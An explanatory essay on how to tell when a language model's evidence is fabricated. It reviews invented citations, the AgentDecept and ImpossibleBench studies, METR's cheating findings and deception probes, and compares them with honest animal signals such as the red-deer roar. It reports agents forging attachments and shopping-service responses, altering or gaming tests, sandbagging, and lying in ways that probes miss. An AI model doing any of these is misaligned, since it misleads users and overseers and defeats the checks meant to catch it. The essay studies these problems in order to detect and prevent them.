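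A reference in a journal article is therefore far more likely to exist than one in a model's answer, but journals are only partly responsible for this. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 preprints with unmatched references through to publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. They also estimate that 78.8% of invented references get past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists.

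Both large audits counted works that a search of titles couldn't find. A citation can also give the wrong authors, journal or year for a real work. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests for these errors by comparing each field with the official record. Other citations get these details right but misstate what the work found. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) treats such unsupported citations as a separate problem from fabricated ones. A title search can't find them because someone has to read the source.

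A source can support the claim it is cited for and still rest on forged data. Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated research articles, and *From existence checking to semantic auditing* traces the trade in fictitious texts back to the 1960s. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* classed 17 of 299 reviews of medical research as heavily contaminated, meaning they each cited at least three paper mill articles. One cited 13 retracted paper mill articles. Another was cited in a January 2023 US federal rule that added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. A model that accurately summarised any of these reviews would pass on the forged data with a genuine citation.

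### Actions that never happened

An agent's report of its own work can contain forgeries too. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music applications. Each task included a pressure, such as an official-looking notice that conflicted with the user's request, a corrupted file or a limit on searches, but still allowed an honest response. A judging model then compared the agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It labelled reports deceptive if they materially misled the user, and did not count honest failures as deception.

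| Model | Runs with a clear verdict, out of 477 | Judged deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 472 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 405 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 466 | 2.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 465 | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 466 | 12.7% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 465 | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 414 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 468 | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 459 | 24.8% |

In one task, the user wanted to forward an email with a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told her so. Another created a text file, gave it the original attachment's name, sent it, and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion. In another run, GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote text that looked like responses from a shopping service, including return numbers, and reported success. The real record contained only errors and no returns.

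Of the 414 deceptive reports that the judge sorted by type, 343 made a false claim, 69 concealed something and two were evasive. The agents faced no penalty for a false report, which may be why so few of them concealed something instead.

The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine models tested, judged the runs. It reached no clear verdict on 72 of GPT-6 Astra's runs. If all 72 were deceptive, Astra's deception rate would be 17%. Each task also had a version without pressure, but the main results don't include separate rates for those runs, so they don't show how much of the deception the pressure caused.

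### Results made to pass

An agent can also produce a genuine log of passing tests without doing the task correctly. To measure how often this happens, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by taking tasks from coding benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. A test might require the answer 3, for example, where the instructions imply 2. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that an agent had altered the tests or written code to get round them.

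GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9%. In general, more capable models cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's audits found many real tests that reject correct fixes, so the situation is realistic.

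Misplaced obedience might explain some of these passes. One prompt told the models to follow the specification and pass all tests, but they couldn't do both. Even when Zhong and colleagues removed the request to pass all tests, though, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time on short problems with contradictory tests. A stricter prompt that told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong cut GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%.

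On the longer tasks, agents cheated less when they could end a task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A grader that gives flagged tasks the same zero as failed ones removes the incentive to flag, because only cheating can then earn a higher score.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. R&D World reports how far the estimate depended on scoring:

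| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

Discarding runs in which models cheat biases the results if the cheating occurs mostly on hard tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. Discarding them also leaves only five results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that METR would have lost data from some of its most informative tasks. The interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

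METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest, 11.3 hours, could be too high, because it counts any cheating that METR missed as success. It could also be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks on which METR caught it cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, so it may omit things METR wanted to say, although the main finding is unflattering to OpenAI.

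### Invention by error and by strategy

The calculation at the start of this section gives the same answer whether a model forges evidence to gain something or gets things wrong by mistake. The cause matters when the user introduces a check. Errors don't adapt to the check, so checking a sample gives a fair idea of how many remain. A strategic forger puts its forgeries in places the check doesn't cover, so a sample can undercount them.

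AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a forged endorsement that seems to have begun as an error and didn't require any agent to plan a deception. A group of AI agents was promoting a tool by email, and an organisation called Heifer replied that it couldn't accept their request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The agents repeated this claim and added to it across tens of emails, until one email said that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, when the agent o3 had done that test.

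Most invented references in published papers look like errors too. Zhao and colleagues found them spread thinly over many papers instead of concentrated in a few thoroughly fake ones, which is consistent with authors accepting a model's suggestions without looking them up. Researchers whose papers contained invented references had also published less than those who wrote comparable papers, so they may have been less likely to notice that a title didn't exist. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that such carelessness can still amount to misconduct when the citations serve as data, as in a count of how many studies found an effect.

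The substitute return label is harder to explain as a mistake, because the agent had seen the attachment fail and gave its own file the original name. Zhang and colleagues judge only whether a report misleads and make no claim about intent.

Training a model against a check can produce errors that evade the check, as deliberate forgeries would. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o supplied 176 references on mental health, of which 35 were invented. Of the invented references, 33 had a DOI, the permanent identifier that leads to an article online. Twelve of these DOIs didn't work, but 21 led to real, unrelated articles. A grader that only tested whether DOIs work would pass those 21. Even if all 141 genuine references also passed, a pass would raise the chance that a reference was genuine only from 80% to 87%. If the developer trained the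 model on that grader's scores, a growing share of its invented references would have working DOIs, and the check would become less reliable. A grader that compared the title in the reference with the title at the link would catch all 21.

### Checks on where evidence came from

A model can produce a log or data table that looks exactly right, so reading the evidence closely may not reveal a forgery. A user can learn more by getting the evidence from a source the model doesn't control.

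A reader can check a citation by finding the work and reading the relevant passage. This exposes an invented work, a wrong author or a claim that the work doesn't make, but not forged data in the work. Screening references by checking whether several models cite the same work takes less effort. Naser found that when at least three of the ten models cited the same work, it existed 95.6% of the time, presumably because different models seldom invent the same title. This would no longer hold for models that had learned their invented titles from the same source.

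She can check a computed result by rerunning the code. An agent that reports a benchmark score of 0.83 without having run anything will probably be caught, since the real score is unlikely to match. Some programs give slightly different results each time, and if she allows a difference of 0.02, the agent can safely exaggerate by about that much. If the dataset was invented, rerunning the code will reproduce the invented result, so she would have to get the data from the instrument or archive it supposedly came from.

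Hidden tests stop an agent from fitting its code to the tests or altering them. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them restored performance on the original tasks and prevented alterations, which were the Claude models' main way of cheating, but it didn't stop agents from fitting their code to the tests. Hiding tests also becomes less effective if an agent can submit repeatedly and see which tests fail, because it will gradually learn what they contain.

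Asking another model to look for cheating is less reliable. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

The strongest protection for a log is to have the test environment write and sign it. The environment uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text of the log. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the log, and the check fails if even one digit of the log has changed. An agent without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for a log it has made up.

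The agent could still attach a genuine log from a different program. To prevent this, the environment can include the time and a fingerprint of the code in each log. The fingerprint is a short string computed from the files, and it changes if anyone edits them. A fingerprint of the tests would show whether the agent had altered those as well, and numbering the runs would reveal any that it left out.

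This depends on keeping the key and the recording software out of the agent's reach, which is difficult if the agent administers the machine it works on. A signature also shows only that the tests passed, not that the program works. If an agent in *ImpossibleBench* left the tests alone and wrote code that returned the wrong answer they expected, the environment would sign an accurate log of a pass, with matching fingerprints. To find the error, the user would have to read the code or run tests that the agent hadn't seen.

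## Animal signals that cannot be faked

A signed test log is reliable only if the agent can't access the signing key. Animals have no third party to certify their signals, and they often gain by seeming larger or healthier than they are. Rivals and mates still respond to many of these signals, partly because some are index signals, which a weaker animal can't produce.

### Cues, indices, costly signals and conventions

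Suppose an animal marks a tree by scratching it as high as it can reach. A smaller animal can't leave as high a mark, however much it would gain. John Maynard Smith and David Harper called this kind of signal an index and distinguished it from a cue. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) defines a cue as a trait that has not evolved to convey information. Biologists also recognise signals that weaker animals could fake.

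| Kind of trait | Why it matches quality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | It varies with quality for some other reason | The tail length at which a bird flies best, if better birds fly best with longer tails |
| Index | A low-quality sender can't produce it | A scratch at the limit of an animal's reach |
| Costly signal, or handicap | A low-quality sender could produce it but would lose more than it gained | A heavy ornament that burdens weak males more than strong ones |
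| Conventional signal | Its form has no necessary link with quality, but other animals punish senders that overstate | Patches of colour that show status in some birds and wasps |

An index can be a less reliable sign of the quality it shows than it seems. For example, an animal that stood on a fallen trunk would leave a higher scratch, and an observer who arrived later would overestimate its size.

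### What a stag's roar reveals

Red deer stags roar at rivals and at females (hinds) during the autumn mating season. A roar starts in the larynx, where the vocal folds' rate of vibration sets the pitch. The sound then passes through the vocal tract, the air passage from the larynx to the lips, which strengthens some frequencies more than others. The strengthened frequencies, called formants, depend on the length of the tract.

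A simple model treats the vocal tract as a uniform tube, closed at the larynx and open at the mouth. If its length is $L$ and the speed of sound is $c$, the resonances are at

$$F_k=\frac{(2k-1)c}{4L},\quad k=1,2,3,\dots$$

so neighbouring resonances are $c/2L$ apart. With $c$ at 350 metres per second, a tube of 50 cm has its lowest resonance at 175 Hz and the others at intervals of 350 Hz. For a tube of 75 cm, the figures are about 117 Hz and 233 Hz. A longer vocal tract therefore produces lower and more closely spaced formants, whatever the pitch.

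Reby and McComb, in *Anatomical constraints generate honesty* (2003), compared pitch and formants in a large collection of roars from wild stags. Young stags had higher voices than adults, but among adults the pitch didn't fall as body weight rose. The lowest formants did fall with weight, and they were also lower in older stags and in those that reproduced more successfully. A stag reaches its lowest formants when it has pulled its larynx as far down as the breastbone allows.

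Pitch is a poor guide to body size because the vocal folds are soft tissue and can grow out of proportion to the skeleton. According to *Volitional exaggeration of body size through fundamental and formant frequency modulation*, male koalas have an extra pair of vocal folds outside the larynx, which gives them a pitch typical of an animal as large as an elephant. The vocal tract is more constrained because it grows with the rest of the body. *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* ranks formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, among the most reliable acoustic predictors of size, with evidence from dozens of mammal species.

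### Whether deer listen for size

The link between formants and reproduction doesn't prove that deer use formants to judge size, because heavy stags might win fights and mates without other deer attending to their roars. Researchers tested this by altering the formants in recorded roars and playing them to deer. *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intrasexual agonistic interactions* (Reby, McComb and colleagues, 2005) reports that when roars simulated a longer vocal tract, stags paid more attention, roared back more often and extended their own vocal tracts further.

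Charlton, Reby and McComb then placed hinds that were ready to mate between two loudspeakers, which played roars that differed only in their formants. The hinds preferred the roars that simulated the larger stag. The University of Sussex (2007) described this as the first experimental evidence from non-human mammals that females use an acoustic cue to size when choosing a mate. Because the roars came from loudspeakers, a stag's actual size, smell or behaviour can't explain the preference.

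Reby, Charlton and colleagues found in *Oestrous red deer hinds prefer male roars with higher fundamental frequencies* that hinds also respond to pitch, preferring higher-pitched roars to lower ones. If hinds treated any deep sound as a sign of a large male, they should have preferred the lower pitch.

### Exaggeration up to the breastbone

In 2001, Fitch and Reby found that deer have a permanently lowered larynx, a trait biologists had long thought unique to humans and explained as an adaptation for speech. In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, Fitch recalls being surprised by the finding. Other researchers have since found the trait in several gazelles and all the big cats. None of these animals makes speechlike sounds, so speech can't be the general explanation.

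A lowered larynx lengthens the vocal tract and makes the caller sound larger. Fallow deer lengthen their vocal tracts by an average of 52% in each groan, according to *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration in the competitive*. Even so, the lowest formants a buck can reach are an accurate guide to his size.

Exaggeration can end in an honest signal. Suppose a large stag's vocal tract measures 50 cm at rest and a small stag's 46 cm, and each could lengthen his by half by lowering his larynx. If only the small stag did this, his vocal tract would reach 69 cm and he would sound much larger than his rival. Selection would then favour large stags that lowered theirs too. Once every stag pulls his larynx down to the breastbone, the lengths are 75 cm and 69 cm, and the large stag sounds larger again. Hinds that have heard only such stags aren't misled, just as receivers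 in Kartik's model correctly discount an exaggeration they expect.

This history is inferred from living animals, since nobody observed the earlier stages. It explains why stags sound larger than other mammals of their size, while larger stags still sound larger than smaller ones. The larynx can descend only as far as the breastbone, which is further down in larger stags because their necks are longer. Without that limit, a small stag could sound as large as a big one.

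A stag can sound smaller than he is by not fully extending his vocal tract, but he can't sound larger. His roar therefore proves that he is at least a certain size, much as part of a test log can prove a minimum count, such as "at least five". If listeners assume that he is no larger than he sounds, he gains by extending his vocal tract as far as he can. This may be why stags extended theirs further when they heard a large rival.

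### How far people can fake their size

Human formants also depend on the length of the vocal tract, but people can change that length at will by moving the larynx and lips. Pisanski and Reby (2021), in *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, measured how much this helps a speaker who wants to seem taller. They recorded 20 men and 20 women saying vowels, first in their natural voices and then while trying to sound large and small, in varying order. In a first experiment, 97 listeners estimated the speakers' heights from the recordings.

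When speakers tried to sound large, listeners overestimated men's height by 3.4 cm on average and women's by 1.9 cm. When speakers tried to sound small, listeners underestimated their height by about 4 cm. The men's real heights had a standard deviation of 7 cm, so an extra 3.4 cm would move a man of average height ahead of about a fifth of the other men.

The deception changed the height estimates, but the voices still carried information about height. The correlation between men's real and estimated heights was 0.44 for natural voices and 0.48 for exaggerated ones. Taller men lowered their formants more than shorter men did, so their voices still differed. Formant spacing accounted for 58% of the variation in men's heights in exaggerated speech, while formant measures accounted for 14% to 40% within each sex in natural speech. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since there were only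 20 men. But it fits the evidence from deer, because men can lengthen their vocal tracts further than they do in ordinary speech, and a man who does so reveals more about where his limit is.

After estimating the heights, listeners heard the voices again and judged whether each speaker was talking naturally or trying to sound larger or smaller. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. However, their height estimates had been least accurate for the deceptive voices they now identified correctly. They could recognise the deception when asked about it, but had not allowed for it when estimating height.

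In a second experiment, 98 new listeners judged each voice for deception immediately before estimating the speaker's height. They detected deception about as often as the first group, but their errors in estimating deceptive speakers' heights were half as large. When they correctly identified a speaker as exaggerating, they removed most of the exaggeration from their estimate. Overall, speakers still benefited from exaggerating, because listeners missed about half of the deception.

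Whether the remaining error matters depends on the listener's decision. Pisanski and Reby point out that if all men exaggerate, a woman choosing between them can still rank them. A man deciding whether to fight has to compare his rival with himself, so an overestimate of a few centimetres could make him back down from a fight he would have won. In the second experiment, male listeners who noticed a man exaggerating corrected for it more than female listeners who noticed it did.

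The experiment gave speakers no reward or punishment, and listeners couldn't see them, so it measures what the voice can do rather than how often people use it this way. Humans also control their voices far better than other mammals do. A roaring stag that has already reached his anatomical limit is less able to cheat than a person speaking normally.

### Whether indices need their own explanation

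Biologists disagree about whether "the sender can't fake it" and "the sender wouldn't benefit from faking it" are different explanations of honest signals. The second idea is often associated with Amotz Zahavi, who proposed in 1975 that elaborate displays such as the peacock's train are honest because they handicap the animals that carry them. He called this the handicap principle. It became widely accepted after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that he presented as vindicating it. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, note that Maynard Smith first classed unfakeable signals as "revealing handicaps" and only later called them indices.

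Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014), in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, argue that indices and the cost of dishonesty explain different things about honest signals. An index explains how an animal's body ties the signal to the animal's quality (a proximate explanation). The cost of dishonesty explains why natural selection favours a body that works this way (an ultimate explanation). Biernaskie and colleagues added a mechanism of signal growth to a costly signalling model and found that selection can favour index signals because dishonesty is costly.

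Horns and antlers may be hard to fake because of how they grow. Emlen, Warren and colleagues (2012) propose in *A Mechanism of Extreme Growth and Reliable Signaling in Sexually Selected Ornaments* that the cells in exaggerated ornaments and weapons are unusually sensitive to insulin and related growth signals. These signals rise with nutrition, so a well-fed male would grow a disproportionately large weapon, and an underfed male couldn't choose to do the same. A mutation could break this link by making the weapon grow large regardless of nutrition, but selection will remove the mutation if carrying a large weapon harms an underfed male more than it helps him.

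On this argument, mutations may let an individual's descendants fake a signal that the individual can't. Likewise, a stag can lower his larynx only as far as his breastbone, but evolution could give small stags longer necks if sounding large helped them more than an ill-proportioned neck harmed them.

### One scale from cues to handicaps

The 2018 model by Biernaskie and colleagues starts with a trait that already varies with male quality, such as the best tail length for flying. Let $q$ be a male's quality, $a$ the size of his trait, and $p$ the quality that females infer from it. The trait's ordinary optimum, $n(q)$, is the size that would suit him best if females ignored it, and it rises with quality at a rate $\beta$. With the strength of female preference and the scale of the costs both set to 1, his fitness is

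$$w=e^{p}\,e^{-(a-n(q))^2/2}.$$

The first factor rises as females think better of him, and the second falls as the trait departs from its ordinary optimum.

Let $g=a-n(q)$ be the amount of exaggeration. In an honest equilibrium, females infer quality correctly, so a slightly larger trait raises their estimate at the rate $1/a'(q)$. It also raises the cost at the rate $g$. A male does best where the two are equal, and since $a'(q)=g'(q)+\beta$, this gives

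$$g'(q)=\frac{1}{g}-\beta.$$

The lowest-quality male doesn't exaggerate because he has no lower-quality male to distinguish himself from. Exaggeration rises with quality and levels off as it approaches $1/\beta$. The last column of the table shows the second factor of the fitness formula at these limits, leaving out what the male gains from females.

| Slope $\beta$ | Exaggeration approached by the best males | Other fitness given up |
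|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% |

When the slope is steep, cheating lowers a low-quality male's fitness because the trait he would have to copy is far above his own optimum. Suppose $\beta=1$ and a male near the limit copies one whose quality is one unit higher. His success with females is multiplied by 2.72, but he is now two units above his own optimum instead of one, so the second factor in his fitness falls to 22% of its previous value. He ends up with 61% of the fitness he would have had by being honest.

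With a shallow slope, a poor male can copy a slightly better one with little harm to himself. Better males then have to exaggerate more to stand out, and the trait becomes a handicap. With a very steep slope, the signal stays honest with hardly any exaggeration and is almost the same as the original cue. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that the barn swallow's modest tail began as a strong cue and the peacock's train as a weak one. In an earlier study they cite, the best tail length for flying conveyed almost all the information about a male swallow's quality.

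Indices have no fixed place on this scale. Biernaskie and colleagues expect mechanisms that tie a signal to quality to evolve whether the signal is a small or large burden on the male, because the mechanism spares a low-quality male the burden of a dishonest attempt. Their model assumes that females perceive the trait perfectly. In nature, females might make so many mistakes with a weak cue that they never start using it, and it then wouldn't develop into a handicap.

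### Trade-offs instead of costs

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, accept physical constraints as a proximate explanation of honesty but reject costly signalling theory as the ultimate one. They argue that honesty depends on how a sender's fitness would change if it signalled differently, not on how much fitness an honest sender loses by signalling.

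Their argument can be followed with a chick that begs its parent for food. Let $B(z)$ be the chick's benefit from an amount $z$, and $\hat z$ the amount that the parent does best to give a chick in that condition. Begging also affects the chick in other ways, such as by using energy, and a trade-off function $T(z)$ collects these effects. Számadó and colleagues derive the general form that makes honest begging stable. Near $\hat z$, the chick's total fitness is then

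$$B(z)+T(z)\approx B(\hat z)+D-\varepsilon(z-\hat z)^2,\quad \varepsilon>0.$$

$D$ is the effect of honest begging on the chick's fitness, apart from the food it brings. It can depend on the chick's condition, but the chick can't change its condition by begging for more, so $D$ doesn't affect how much it should beg for. If $\varepsilon=1$, begging for one unit too much lowers the chick's fitness by 1 whether $D$ is −3, 0 or 3. Honest begging can therefore in itself lower the chick's fitness, leave it unchanged or even raise it. In models that multiply the components of fitness instead of adding them, the terms are less independent, but an honest signal can still in itself leave fitness unchanged or raise it.

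The proof shows that such equilibria are possible, which refutes the claim that every honest signal must be costly, but it doesn't show how common they are. Számadó and colleagues choose the trade-off function to fit the honest outcome, and a real animal may not face a trade-off of that shape. They acknowledge that their method can't show whether a population would reach an honest equilibrium or settle at a partly dishonest one.

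Some evidence favours the view of Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023) that honest signals need not be costly. *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* cites studies in which the peacock's train didn't hinder movement and males with longer trains took off faster. It also describes a signalling game played by people, who were honest whenever senders of different quality faced different trade-offs, whether the honest signal was costly, free or beneficial.

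The two camps are closer than their argument over names suggests. Biernaskie and colleagues also say that an honest signal can reduce fitness very little, as long as faking it would reduce fitness a lot. But their model assumes that any departure from the ordinary optimum lowers a male's fitness unless females respond to it, so it can't produce a signal that would benefit him without that response. The camps mainly disagree about whether this assumption fits most animals.

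If honesty depends on senders facing different trade-offs, dishonesty should appear where they face the same one. In an example from Számadó, Zachar and Penn, edible butterflies can copy the warning pattern of toxic ones if both can grow it equally easily, and predators will then avoid both. Large signals can also be dishonest. In the model in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, both honest and dishonest signals became exaggerated. Honest ones grew larger under the same conditions because they also served as weapons.

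A physical limit still matters in practice when the reward for seeming strong increases. In the 2018 model, doubling the strength of female preference doubles the exaggeration that the best males approach. But a stag whose larynx already touches his breastbone can't lower it further to deepen his formants, however strongly hinds prefer low ones. Over many generations, the same preference could favour longer necks, and hinds would have to relearn what size of stag goes with a given roar.

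## Which signals from a language model are hard to fake

Evolution can loosen the physical limits that keep a stag's roar honest, but only over many generations. Training can change a language model much faster. A signal from a model therefore counts as an index only if it depends causally on the property it shows and training cannot produce the signal without that property.

The sentence "I checked every file" fails both conditions. A model can write it without opening a file, and a grader that rewards it will make it more common whether or not the model checks anything. The correct factors of a large number that the user has just generated meet both conditions. Training that rewards correct factors of new numbers can succeed only by making the model better at factoring.

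Two papers apply the biologists' idea to AI. *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) uses Maynard Smith and Harper's categories to classify all the signals of its simulated agents as symbolic, meaning that the link between a signal's form and what it stands for is arbitrary. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking for "unfakeable" signals from AI companies about their own conduct. It treats fakeability as a matter of degree, and its biological example is the gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator.

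A user who wants to check a language model has four better candidates for hard-to-fake signals: success on new problems, records written by the environment, the model's internal activations, and the reasoning it writes before it answers. Calling these index signals is an analogy, since the researchers who study them don't use that term.

### Solving a new problem

A correct solution to a hard new problem shows that the model can solve at least some problems of that kind. A model without the ability could succeed only by luck, and the evaluator can make that very unlikely by asking several questions. A model that guesses on ten four-option questions will get them all right about once in a million attempts.

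A problem has to be new to test a model's ability, because the model could otherwise repeat a solution from its training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that training data had contaminated the result, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the V8 browser engine. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Those two are better evidence of ability than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised a published account of them.

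Failure is much weaker evidence of what a model can do than success is, because a model that can solve a problem can still give a wrong answer. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to do badly on maths questions in English but perform normally in any other language. An evaluator who tested such a model only in English would underestimate it, but a few correct solutions in French would show that it was more capable.

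Suppose half of all models can solve a problem, and one in five of those hides that ability. A model that fails the test still has a 17% chance of being able to solve the problem. If every able model hid its ability, that chance would be 50%, the same as before the test.

Optimising a model for success doesn't weaken the link between its score and its ability as long as the problems stay new, because the model needs the ability to solve them. If the evaluator reuses problems, training can raise the score through memorisation instead. Rewarding failure, for example by placing lighter restrictions on models that seem weak, makes a low score even less informative.

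### Records of what an agent did

When an agent runs a command, the operating system can record it in a log. The entry depends on the command, regardless of what the agent later says about it. Training changes the agent but not the recording software, so if the agent can't forge or alter the log, training can't lead it to produce an entry without running the command.

Training can still teach an agent to take an action without its usual purpose. Suppose a grader awards a point whenever the log shows that the agent opened the file containing the user's instructions. Training will then favour opening the file, even if its contents don't affect the agent's work. The log entry still proves that the agent opened the file, but it becomes weaker evidence that the agent followed the instructions.

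A record of an action doesn't establish why the agent took it. An agent that deletes a failing test may have found good evidence that the test was obsolete, or it may have deleted the test only to produce a clean result.

The actions surrounding a model's statements often help show whether it is being honest. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden second task that the user hadn't asked for. Other models then rated how suspicious each step was, using the agent's actions and their results but not its reasoning. The best of these monitors had an AUROC of 0.977 in one set of environments. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

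Some claims cannot be checked against the record. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had acquired the goal in training, so its denial was a lie and the other model's was true. The denials could not be told apart from transcripts that left out the models' reasoning, but a detector that used the models' activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

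### How a probe works

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recomputes them in each layer before it produces the next word. A probe is a small classifier that uses the activations to estimate whether the model is being deceptive.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, follow a common recipe. They give a model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the activations from one layer, leaving out the last few words, so that the probe has to work from "The blue whale is the…" and can't depend on whether the finished statement is true. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds a weight for each number. For a list of activations $h$, the probe's score is

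$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

The method fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $s$ is close to 1 after the deceptive instruction and close to 0 after the honest one. The developer then sets an alarm threshold, often at the score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that such a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a fault in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracies above 90% in models trained to reason, but its probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters.

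### Different kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten collections of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma 2 9B, a small model. The table gives the AUROC for five of these collections. The second column is for a probe with the general instructions above, and the third is for the best probe whose instructions described a particular kind of deception, such as concealment.

| Kind of deception | General probe | Best specialised probe |
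|---|---|---|
| Lying in a game when told to | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a false claim when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly in a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The general probe did worse than guessing on lies under pressure. The figures for the specialised probes overstate what a developer could achieve without knowing what kind of lie to expect, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each collection after seeing the results. The best single probe that could be chosen in advance averaged 0.721 across the ten collections, compared with 0.689 for the general probe.

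These results suggest a weakness in the constraint. A model's activations produce its output, so they must differ between a situation where it lies and one where it tells the truth. But that difference doesn't have to be the one the probe learned to recognise. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that simpler kinds of deception probably use separate mechanisms, none of which must be active in every lie. Boxo and colleagues found between 20 and nearly 100 separate activation patterns that carried information about deception, depending on the model.

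A probe may also track something that tends to accompany truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models simple questions with a formatting rule, such as giving the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. They compared true answers that broke the rule, such as "(13)", with false answers that followed it, such as "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B tended to rate the false answers as more truthful, and every earlier probe failed at least one of their tests. Their own probe, whose training examples included instructions to answer falsely, ranked all the answers in this test correctly, but they had designed it to pass and expect that other confusions remain.

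### Lies that training instils

A model that lies because someone told it to may differ internally from one that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations on AI safety, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 0.5. A probe of the 2025 type fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones. Another probe, which used the activations as the model answered "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

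Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with more data, training larger probes on up to 152,980 transcripts. They tested the probes on seven of the same kinds of model trained to lie, plus one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, but 0.63 for the model that underperforms at maths in English. Part of the improvement may come from cleaner tests, since they kept only lies that were also evident from the model's written reasoning. On the typical model, the probability assigned to an admission separated lies from honest replies about as well as the probes did.

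In ordinary work, an agent may deceive even if nobody told or trained it to. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. The agent could report the problem or hide it, for example by fabricating the missing file. Their detector compared activations from each run with stored examples from honest and deceptive runs, using only the steps before the agent's behaviour showed whether it would be honest or deceptive. It had an AUROC of 0.894, and 0.904 when it also ignored the last seven of those steps.

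With a fixed threshold, the detector flagged 216 of 250 deceptive runs and 48 of 250 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of 19%. At these rates, if one run in twenty were deceptive, only about one flag in five would be correct.

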